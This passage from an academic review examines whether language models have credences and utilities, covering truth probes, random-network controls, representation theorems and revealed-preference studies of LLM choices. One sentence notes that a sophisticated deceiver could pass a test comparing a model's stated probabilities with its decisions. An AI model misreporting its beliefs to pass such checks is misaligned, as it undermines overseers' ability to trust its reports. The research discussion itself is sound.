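| Stated by Gemma | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then rescaled so each pair adds up to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-reversal task | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on the true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities are more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Dividing each stated probability by the total for its pair does at least as well and doesn't require access to the activations. Gemma did better still when given both events in one prompt and allowed to reason before answering, with incoherence close to zero, a correlation with the truth of 0.81, and a mean squared error of 0.07. With Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, the method cut incoherence from 0.24 to 0.07 but again did not improve accuracy.

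Zhu and colleagues take their results to suggest that models lose information when they put probabilities into words. But some of the incoherence in the stated figures may be due to chance, because the researchers sampled Gemma's answers at a temperature of 1. Under the sampling theory above, with the same $N$ and $\beta$, random variation alone would produce an average gap of 0.16 for two complementary events with underlying probabilities of 0.5.

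### Coherence found or imposed

The table shows that without the sign-reversal task, incoherence on the test questions is nine times as high, but the correlation with the truth barely changes. The method therefore adds nearly all the coherence through this task, while it finds the information about dice with or without it.

The encoder gives roughly opposite numbers to complementary questions that it has never seen, so the method does find a pattern, but that pattern could partly reflect wording. A feature that is positive for "a number other than 5" and negative for "a 5" would also reverse between the two questions of a pair. It would correlate with the true probability too, because rolling any particular number is usually unlikely and not rolling it is usually likely. Zhu and colleagues checked how their ten numbers relate to six features of the questions and found that $z$ was related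 mainly to the true probability. However, none of the six features records whether a question has this kind of negative wording.

The training also doesn't determine which direction of $z$ means "more likely". If the encoder and decoder both reversed the sign of $z$, they would perform both tasks equally well, and every probability $P$ would become $1 - P$. This may explain why, among Gemma's other layers, the recovered probabilities have a correlation of 0.77 with the truth at layer 29 but −0.76 at layer 25, although incoherence is low at both. Incoherence is lowest at layer 10, where the correlation with the truth is weakest.

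The strength of the supposed credence is also undetermined. If $z = 1$ meant log odds of 2, the pair would have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, which also add up to 1. So coherence alone cannot distinguish a mild expectation from a strong one, or a credence in rain from a credence in no rain. Choosing between them requires some link to the truth or to the model's behaviour.

### Whether a model ought to be coherent

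A method that enforces coherence will misdescribe a model whose credences are incoherent. *Are language models rational?* allows for such models, since its definition of credence does not require a model's credences in a proposition and its negation to add up to 1. The paper treats this condition as a norm and discusses which models it applies to.

*Are language models rational?* argues that whether coherence norms apply to a model depends on what its internal states are for. A belief is defective if it is false. But the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are for prediction, so a false representation that helps it predict well is not defective. Such a model might represent the world without having beliefs. There is also no reason to require coherence from it, because the text it learns from contradicts itself. If later training rewards truthful answers, however, the paper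 argues that truth can become part of what the internal states are for. They may then be beliefs, and coherence norms apply to them.

The philosopher James Joyce argued that aiming at truth requires coherence. Suppose a model has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared differences between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). The model's penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.50 in either case. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is certain to be more accurate.

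The argument is weakest where it infers the aim of a model's states from the model's training. *Are language models rational?* acknowledges that people who rate a model's answers reward what they believe to be true, so the training might equally give those states the aim of pleasing raters. The paper also concedes that incoherent answers from a trained assistant are hard to interpret, because they might result from a failure of rationality or from learning incoherent text faithfully. Either way, a norm for how credences should be is a poor guide to what a particular model's credences are.

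### Standards for a belief-like representation

Keeling and Street separate three claims: that scientists mean it literally when they attribute credences to models, that models plausibly have credences, and that current methods might fail to measure them. They support the first by noting that scientists want to train honest models, and so distinguish measuring a model's confidence from merely getting well-calibrated numbers out of it. On the second, credences might best explain, for example, how a model navigates a simulated space, though learned patterns in text could also explain this. Better probes would improve the measurements, but they can help show that models have credences only if there is a standard for what counts as finding a belief.

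Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four such standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what the probe reads should mostly be true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answers.
- *Coherence*: the readings should roughly obey logic and probability, extend to compound sentences, and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased.
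- *Uniformity*: one way of decoding should work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Levinstein and Herrmann arrived at these standards partly by seeing earlier probes fail. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The original probes had evidently found something that correlated with truth only in simple affirmative sentences.

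A method by Burns and colleagues, which searches for a coherent pattern instead of using labels, also failed on sentences rephrased with negations. Herrmann and Levinstein think it failed because too many things are coherent, including the set of sentences true in some imaginary world. Accuracy has a similar weakness. Researchers need sentences whose truth is settled to train and test a probe, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to look up, so a probe could learn any of those properties.

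If uniformity held, a probe tested on settled facts could be trusted on disputed ones. Herrmann and Levinstein cite mildly discouraging evidence from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false in a model's activations can differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the uniformity standard is partly pragmatic. A model could track truth in a piecemeal way that people find hard to decode, and it would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

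### Random networks as a control

A more basic problem is that a probe can find a pattern unrelated to anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that interpretability researchers need to check for similar false positives, and proposes running each method on networks that cannot contain the mechanism in question, such as copies with random weights.

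Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the real model and on $B$ random copies. The estimated probability of doing at least this well by luck is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

where $k$ is the number of random copies whose probes do at least as well as the real one. With 100 copies, $\hat{p}$ is 0.01 if none does as well and 0.13 if twelve do.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes of BERT for whether a film review is positive or negative. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes of random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes of the small language model Pythia-160m estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The vectors for the names accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation before any layer had processed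 them. Later layers of the trained model did significantly better than random layers, so they had added some information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The untrained networks in X's experiments on hidden Markov models are a reason for similar caution. Truth probes need the same control, since information about words like "not" and "capital" survives a pass through random layers. As a related check, the Qwen study included some false statements with exactly the same words as the true ones in a different order. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports a probe score of 0.90 on these, where 0.5 is chance, which a count of words could not achieve. The dice study has no comparison with a randomised Gemma, which would show how much of Gemma's coherence comes from the wording of the questions.

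Different controls rule out different explanations. If a probe does better on a trained network than on a random one, training matters, but it could just as well have taught the model which sentences people often write. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats false positives as a lesser problem than the fact that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

### Truth, popularity and assent

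A probe meant to find a model's credences may instead find a direction in the activations that tracks how widely people assert a sentence, or one that tracks how likely the model is to say yes. These alternatives are particularly hard to rule out. A popularity direction would be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent and the same across subjects. An assent direction would have the same properties in a model that usually answers correctly. Both directions come from training, so both would pass the random-network test. Accuracy, coherence and uniformity are therefore not enough to show that a probe has found credences.

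Well-chosen examples can weaken each rival explanation of what a probe detects. True sentences that contradict a common misconception help distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks popularity. Telling the model to answer falsely helps distinguish truth from assent, because the model's answer should reverse while its credence stays the same. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same reading, the probe is more likely to be responding to the state of affairs than to the sentence.

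Use is the standard that bears most directly on whether a representation works as a belief, but some tests of it are too easy. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false and altered its activations along a supposed truth direction. If the answers change, the model uses that direction, but altering a direction that tracks assent would change them too. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test, in which a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. The experimenter alters the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it looks false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation has affected a practical judgement that didn't require the model to agree with a statement.

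*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes models that choose flights for a user whose preferences they have to infer. Probes could decode the models' beliefs about those preferences, but errors in the decoded beliefs did not significantly predict errors in the choice of flight. The paper points out that the beliefs might still matter, for instance if several flights were about equally good, and concludes that the probes cannot show whether the beliefs affect the choice.

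In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) intervened on models' internal representations. They gave models a question together with a false suggestion, such as that the capital of France is New York. To measure how strongly each answer was represented, they copied activations into a separate run of the model, had it write about what the activations contained, and counted how often the text mentioned Paris or New York. Amplifying one answer's representation steered the final answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases.

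This is good evidence of use, but what the model uses may not be a credence. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a concept that guides the response, whether or not the model holds anything to be true. In Gemma, the correct answer's median lead over the wrong one fell from 0.45 to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer in a harmless sentence, such as "New York is a city". When the prompt told the model to treat the user's false claim as authoritative, the wrong answer had a median lead of 0.49. A model could follow that instruction and prepare to write "New York" while still being almost certain that the capital of France is Paris.

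None of these experiments tests the *degree* of a belief. If a probe reads a credence of 0.7 in rain, editing the activations until it reads 0.3 should change the model's behavior as a drop in credence would. With the utilities in the earlier umbrella example, the model should stop recommending the umbrella when the reading falls below 0.5. If carrying an umbrella were worth 8 instead of 5, the model should stop only below 0.2. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from a direction that tracked popularity or assent. But the predicted thresholds depend on the model having those utilities, which a probe for truth cannot measure.

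## Inferring credences and utilities from choices

Someone who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may think it's unlikely but hate getting wet. Decision theorists have worked out when a pattern of choices can distinguish between these explanations, and researchers now apply their methods to neural networks.

### What choices determine

The statistician Leonard Savage considered an agent who ranks *acts*, each of which gives a consequence for every possible state of the world. A betting ticket, for example, pays £10 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Savage set out axioms for the ranking, such as that whatever two acts have in common should not affect which one the agent prefers. He proved that if a ranking satisfies all the axioms, an expected-utility maximiser could have produced it. Only one assignment of credences then fits the ranking, and the utilities are fixed except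 for their scale and zero point. Decision theorists call such a result a *representation theorem*.

*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the credences are unique only under the implicit assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £20 if it stays dry. If a pound is worth the same in any weather, the agent's credence in rain is 2/3, because 2/3 × 10 = 1/3 × 20. But if the agent spends all its winnings on ice cream, which costs £1 on wet days and £2 on dry ones, a pound is worth twice as much in the rain, and the agent's credence is 1/2, because 1/2 × 2 × 10 = 1/2 × 20.

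The two descriptions agree about every other ticket as well:

| Ticket | Expected utility: credence 1/2, pounds worth double in rain | Expected utility: credence 2/3, pounds worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| £10 if it rains | 10.0 | 6.67 |
| £15 if it stays dry | 7.5 | 5.00 |
| £20 if it stays dry | 10.0 | 6.67 |
| £24 if it stays dry | 12.0 | 8.00 |

Each figure on the right is two-thirds of the one on the left, so the ranking is the same. This happens because the expected utility of an act $f$ is

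$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(s, f(s))$$

where $s$ ranges over the states. Choices depend only on the products of credence and utility. One can multiply the credence in a state by any positive number and divide the utilities in that state by the same number. Rescaling the credences so that they add up to 1 then changes every act's expected utility by the same factor.

Insisting on a prize of constant value does not solve the problem, because the resulting credence depends on which prize the theorist treats as constant. If the tickets paid out in ice creams, the agent's ranking would still satisfy Savage's axioms, and the theorem would give 1/2 as the only possible credence. Choices made after the weather is known do not show which prize is constant, because they compare prizes only within one kind of weather.

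The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a framework in which an agent ranks propositions by how welcome their truth would be. Even a complete ranking of this kind can leave the credences open. If a proposition that is certain to be true has utility 0, the same ranking results from

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,(1 + c\,U(X)), \qquad U'(X) = \frac{U(X)}{1 + c\,U(X)}$$

for any number $c$ that keeps $1 + c\,U(X)$ positive for every proposition. Let the credence in rain be 1/2, with utility −1 for rain and 1 for a dry day. If $c$ is −1/3, the credence in rain becomes 2/3, and the utilities become −0.75 and 1.5. The credences are unique only if the utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

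All of this assumes that the agent chooses well. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that, without this assumption, an observer cannot separate an agent's preferences from its mistakes using behaviour alone. Someone who goes out in the rain without an umbrella might plan badly and dislike getting wet, or plan perfectly and enjoy it. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. One is that the agent plans perfectly and wants exactly whatever it ends up doing. The observer therefore needs assumptions about how the agent goes wrong.

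Even quantities that choices determine in principle can be hard to estimate. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents that tend to pick options with higher expected utility. From their choices, he estimated the strength of this tendency well but learned little about their credences and utilities, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Including choices with known probabilities should in theory have fixed the utilities, but for the same number of choices it narrowed the range of plausible values by less than 1 per cent.

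### Having credences and being describable by them

A realist about credences can ask whether a representation theorem shows what an agent believes or only how someone could describe the agent. Zynda argues in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that these are different, because preferences that fit expected-utility theory also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes the expected-utility framework.

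*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives several examples, including a scale that replaces each probability $p$ with $9p + 1$. A probability of 0.7 for rain becomes 7.3, and 0.3 for no rain becomes 3.7. These numbers add up to 11, but an agent that subtracts 1 from each and divides by 9 before weighting its utilities will make the same choices as one that uses the original probabilities.

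The ice-cream example is harder to dismiss than the example of 7.3 and 0.7. One could say that those two numbers describe the same credence in different units, as 59 degrees Fahrenheit is 15 Celsius, which would fit Rescorla's view that a credence does not depend on the numbers used to describe it. But in the ice-cream example, an agent with credence 1/2 is as confident of a dry day as of rain, while an agent with credence 2/3 is more confident of rain. No change of units turns equal confidence into unequal confidence, so if credences are real states, the two agents are in different ones.

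*Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* makes the related objection that theorems like Savage's supply a unique probability function but do not guarantee that it measures the agent's confidence. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, likewise deny that such theorems can establish what degrees of belief and utilities are. One difficulty is that people's preferences often violate the axioms. Savage's theorem then assigns these people no credences, though they presumably have some.

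A theorem may still be useful for measurement. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes measuring degrees of belief and desire from justifying claims about rational ones. Frank Ramsey's method, from the 1920s, starts with a proposition whose truth does not matter to the agent in itself, such as that a coin lands heads. Suppose the agent prefers tea to coffee but is indifferent between a bet that gives it tea on heads and coffee on tails and a bet that does the reverse. Its credence in heads must then be 1/2. The experimenter can use the coin to measure the agent's utilities, then use those utilities to measure its other credences. This works only if the agent does not care about the coin toss itself, which the experimenter has to know from some other source.

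### Two hundred image classifiers

*Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) fits a model of this kind to 200 networks that sort small pictures into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. In the model, each network gives up some utility to learn about a picture, forms a posterior over the ten classes, and picks the label with the highest expected utility. The paper tests groups of 20 networks with the same design, trained for different lengths of time.

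To separate belief from utility, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy took the prior from how often each class appeared in the test pictures, and worked out the posteriors from each network's errors. If 70 per cent of the pictures that a network labels "cat" are cats, its credence in "cat" when it gives that label is 0.7. The networks pass the test if none could gain by systematically swapping one label for another, or by adopting another network's way of distinguishing pictures along with the effort it requires. All five designs passed by what they regard as a large margin.

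The test allows a wide range of utilities. Suppose that the other 30 per cent of pictures labelled "cat" are dogs, and that pictures labelled "dog" are 80 per cent dogs and 20 per cent cats. Let a correctly labelled cat have utility 1, a correctly labelled dog utility $v$, and a mistake utility 0. Relabelling the supposed cats as dogs would not raise expected utility if 0.3$v$ is at most 0.7, and relabelling the supposed dogs as cats would not raise it if 0.2 is at most 0.8$v$. Both conditions hold for any $v$ from 0.25 to 2.33. Comparing networks adds constraints, but Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy stress that a set of utilities and costs still explains the data equally well. If there is only one network, some learning cost always makes its way of distinguishing pictures look optimal.

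They therefore selected the solution with the fewest substantial utilities. For one network design, VGG16, this solution gave correctly labelled trucks a utility of 170.69 and ships 1.43, which they interpret as giving trucks about 100 times the priority. But when the training program reduced its step size every 30 passes through the data instead of every 20, the utilities were 11.90 for trucks and 145.99 for ships. A ranking that reverses after such a change is poor evidence of a network's preferences.

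Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy used their fitted model to predict how accurately networks would classify each class after training on pictures with an untested amount of noise, and the largest error was 5.9 percentage points. But they derived the credences by assuming that each network's beliefs match its actual error rates, so an overconfident network would get the same credences as a well-calibrated one that made the same mistakes.

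### Weights on reasons

Language models allow a richer test because researchers can ask them for probabilities, reasons and decisions about the same case. In June 2026 Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked eight versions of models from four families to choose between two options, such as two drugs. Each drug had a low, medium or high level of efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the one that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years. Freedman and Toni fitted the choices in 400 problems with

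$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, d_f$$

where $d_f$ is how many levels better option A is on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight on that attribute. If efficacy has weight 1.0 and safety 0.7, and A is two levels better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety, the sum is 0.6 and the model picks A with probability 0.65.

On 100 new problems, the fitted weights predicted 80.4 per cent of choices. The attribute that a model named as most important in its explanation had the largest weighted contribution only 61.0 per cent of the time. Freedman and Toni then looked at 314 cases where the two attributes differed. Deleting the attribute with the largest weighted contribution changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of these cases, while deleting the one the model had named changed it in 36.0 per cent.

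This is good evidence that the weights describe something that affects the choices, but the method does not separate belief from utility. A large weight on safety could mean the model thinks safe drugs lead to better outcomes, or that it dislikes unsafe drugs whatever the outcome. If the model cares only about the objective in the prompt, the weights reflect beliefs about how to achieve it. Freedman and Toni claim only that the models have "superficial belief", a stable pattern in how they weigh attributes within one kind of decision.

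### Testing a stated probability against decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested whether the probability a model states could be the credence behind its decisions. They gave models 200 patient cases in each of four medical tasks, which concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

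To separate belief from utility, one must assume that the utility of a decision may depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on the evidence in the patient's record. Otherwise, one could explain any behaviour without beliefs about illness, by supposing that the model assigns the highest utility to whichever decision it makes for each record.

If the stated probability is the model's credence, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decisions should carry no further information about who is ill. Suppose a model gives many patients a probability of 0.3, and half of those it diagnoses are ill, but only a fifth of those it clears. Its decisions then use information about illness that the stated probability leaves out. Higher stated probabilities should also push the model towards decisions that are more valuable when the patient is ill.

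All 16 combinations of model and task failed the requirement about information, though often narrowly. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 15 per cent on average for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for the others. Nine combinations clearly met the requirement about direction, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and one violated it.

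A model that fails a test may still have a credence. If it has a stable credence but reports it with random error, its decisions will contain information that a single report misses. Passing is also limited evidence. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some approximately rational agent with the stated credences. They note that passing is closer to failing to refute the report than to confirming it, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

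The tests also provide little evidence about the strength of a credence. Both depend only on which patients get the same probability and which get a higher one. Squaring every probability, so that 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.3 becomes 0.09, would in theory leave the results unchanged. Some approximately rational agent with the squared credences and suitable utilities would therefore behave the same way.

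### From stated probabilities to utilities

In May, much the same group used the same tasks and models to estimate utilities in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). They separated belief from utility by taking each model's stated probability to be its credence. They then found the disutilities of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the model's decisions. For example, if a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm and deferring is not an option, a model should diagnose illness whenever its credence exceeds 0.2. Decisions reveal only the ratios of the disutilities, because doubling them all has the same effect as making the model choose more consistently.

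To check the assumption, the researchers added random noise to the stated probabilities. Shifts of about 10 per cent changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5 per cent, and averaging five reports changed the ratios by less than 2 per cent. These checks address random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a model starts to diagnose illness at a credence of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, but always states odds twice as high as its credence implies. It will seem to switch at odds of 1 to 2, so the researchers will infer that it treats a missed illness as twice as bad as a false alarm, when it actually treats it as four times as bad. The ice-cream example has the same structure.

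The fitted costs reproduced between 61 and 82 per cent of each model's decisions, while the costs that models reported when asked reproduced between 24 and 60 per cent.

Yamin and colleagues ran a more demanding check by changing either a model's costs or its beliefs and testing whether the other stayed fixed. When they told a model which costs to use, the predicted improvement in its decisions correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvement. Much of the mismatch arose because models adopted the new costs imperfectly. When they instead gave a model the correct probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 once they let the fitted costs change too, so information that should have changed only the model's beliefs apparently also changed its preferences.

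Giving a model its own stated probability also changed its fitted costs substantially. If its decisions already depended on that probability, repeating it in the prompt should have made little difference. One explanation is that the model seldom uses a definite probability unless the prompt contains one. The fitted credences and costs would then summarise its decisions under one prompt without corresponding to two separate states in the model.

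### One hidden belief and many decisions

In September Smolin and Wilder addressed some of these problems by inferring one hidden belief from many answers, treating a stated probability as only one noisy sign of it. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying secret werewolves in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked for three probability judgements and 13 decisions.

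Twelve of the decisions came in equivalent sets. For example, the model might have to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20 per cent. In another version, it might have to decide whether to screen given that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. In a third, it might have to decide whether to accept a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. Someone who cares only about the stated harms or points should change their decision at a probability of 20 per cent in every version.

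The experimenters thus set the stakes themselves and separate belief from utility by assuming that the model adopts those stakes. They also assume that a stronger belief never makes the matching decision less likely, and use the stated probability to set the scale of the hidden belief. Smolin and Wilder tested the model of a single hidden belief by using it to predict answers they had held back. For capable models, it ordered between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

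They then fitted the model without one of the three versions, or without one of the areas, and tested it on the part they left out. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they examined in detail, also switched close to the instructed probability in each version. Weaker models were often more reluctant to act when the decision was a bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be due to risk aversion, which would be a matter of utility, not belief.

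For GPT-5.6 Terra, an ice-cream explanation, in which the model values points differently when the patient is ill, now looks strained. Its stated probabilities would have to be distorted by exactly enough to cancel that hidden difference, and the same distortion would have to go unnoticed in the version with a probability threshold, which mentions no costs or points. However, the prompts asked for reasoning before each answer, so a model could write down an estimate and compare it with the threshold. The coherence may therefore come partly from calculations in the text. The estimate would still be useful for prediction, but it might not exist until the model had written it.

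### Games with a known partner

Decisions that involve other agents add another ambiguity. In a public-goods game, a player can keep a token or contribute it. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.4 to the player and gives 0.9 to a partner. The player loses 0.6 by contributing, but gains 0.9 if the partner copies the contribution in the next round. Contributing is therefore worthwhile for a selfish player whose credence in being copied is above 2/3. A player who expects nothing in return would contribute only if they put more than 40 per cent of the weight on the partner's payoff and the rest on their own. Contributing could therefore reflect either trust or generosity.

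In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts removed much of this uncertainty by telling the models the partner's rule (*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*). They then assumed the models believed the rule and used it. The partner followed a fixed script in a public-goods game, a game about avoiding a collective loss and a game about managing a shared resource. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 500 scenarios for each game.

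For each model, they jointly estimated how much weight it places on its own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, and how it departs from good planning, for instance by looking only one round ahead, repeating its last move or choosing at random. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's preferences from its planning errors. Assuming from the start that near-optimal choices are more likely, as they did, is one way to separate them.

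As a check, they instructed the models to adopt 23 personas with known priorities. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. But when a persona cared only about the environment, its average estimated weight on the environment should have been 1 in both games, and it was 0.99 in the collective-loss game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Without a persona, the models weighted their own and the partner's payoffs about equally in standard questionnaires on social preferences, but gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in the games.

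Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those that assumed the model perfectly pursued its instructed priorities. This supports the fitted model as a whole. But Abels and colleagues transferred the preferences and the planning errors together, so the result does not show that they separated the two correctly. They acknowledge that fitting both does not establish a unique separation.

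### Whether successful prediction is enough

These results matter most for interpretationism, the view that having beliefs and desires requires nothing more than successful prediction of this kind. Smolin and Wilder take their statement of the view from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025). An interpretationist can argue that GPT-5.6 Terra meets the standard, because a single number inferred from some of its answers predicts its decisions in new kinds of problem. People attribute beliefs to each other on similar evidence, without inspecting each other's brains. A model can also fail the standard, as the weaker models do.

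An interpretationist can accept that choices sometimes don't determine credences. If credence 1/2 with one set of utilities and credence 2/3 with another are equally good at predicting everything the agent would do, there may be no further fact about which credence it has. Usually there is more behaviour to consider, such as what the agent says about the weather or how it reacts when the price of ice cream changes.

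A *representationalist* replies that a credence is an internal state that represents a hypothesis and helps to guide reasoning and action. Choices are evidence of that state, but two systems can make the same choices for different reasons. For example, the two systems for estimating velocity, one with a stored prior and one with a table, gave the same answers until the frequencies changed. On this view, an agent can have credence 1/2 rather than 2/3 even if no choice would reveal it.

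The interpretationist can answer that a full set of predictions would include what each system would do after such a change, and so would distinguish the two. But it would not distinguish a system that represents uncertainty from one with a table large enough to cover every possible situation. Representationalists count this against interpretationism, while interpretationists can reply that nobody will ever encounter such a table.

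Representationalists have difficulty explaining degrees of belief, because a representation seems to be either present or absent. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (2021) proposes that degrees depend on a thinker's dispositions to form representations and attitudes towards them. On such a view, a network's credence need not be a stored number, but it would depend on the network's internal representations, not only on its choices.

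An experiment could show where the two sides disagree about a particular network. Smolin and Wilder suggest that researchers can learn from a model's behaviour what to look for inside it. Researchers could infer a hidden belief about kidney disease from a model's decisions, then weaken it by editing activations, as in the umbrella test for a credence in rain. If screening, betting and calling the disease likely all became less frequent by the predicted amounts, both sides could agree that the model had a credence. If each decision depended on separate activations, a representationalist who requires a single internal state could not attribute one credence to the model. An interpretationist still could, because that credence would predict the unaltered model's decisions as well as before.

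## Probing language models for utilities

In the ice-cream example, choices did not separate credence from utility because each bet involved both. Choices between guaranteed outcomes avoid this problem because there are no probabilities to weigh. Researchers have used such choices to fit a utility for each option, then trained probes to find those utilities in a model's activations.

### From choices to a probe

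For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to choose which pairs to ask about, favoring pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

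Mazeika and colleagues also asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, since some models always answer "A" (or always "B") when they prefer neither outcome. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next and follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

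$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $z$. If the means are 1.2 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses $x$ with probability 0.79. If both variances are 2, the probability falls to 0.66. The variance therefore describes how inconsistent the choices are, not how uncertain the outcome is.

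They ran each description through the model by itself, recorded the activations, and trained a linear probe to turn these activations into a mean and a variance that would predict the model's choices. The ordinary fit can give each outcome whatever mean and variance suit the data, while the probe has to calculate them from the activations. Probes were more accurate in larger models, where they came close to the ordinary fit, and in deeper layers.

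The ordinary fit also improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models contain representations of utility. Their probe results show that the activations for a single outcome help predict later choices about it, but they do not show that the model uses this information when it chooses.

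### Three readings of the same number

Suppose a probe returns a high number for "a child recovers from an illness". The number could reflect the model's own utility, a state that leads it to favour that outcome. It could be the model's estimate of what someone else would prefer, such as a typical person or a character it is playing. Or it could reflect how likely the model is to give a certain answer, such as picking that option when asked.

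The coherence of fitted utilities does not show whose preferences they are. Mazeika and colleagues used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B after telling it that it was a particular politician. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. The method thus recovers coherent preferences for a person the model is imitating, and the default assistant might be another such character.

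A model's explicit estimates of other people's preferences can be less orderly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for an item. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $18 for a clock, they should be indifferent between the lamp and the clock plus $12. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' judgments. Amounts of money are a stricter test than choices between two options, because a model can rank a lamp above a clock every time and still misjudge the difference in price. The contrast with the more orderly choices found by Mazeika and colleagues is therefore not enough to show that those choices come from the models' own utilities.

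### Log-probabilities or utilities

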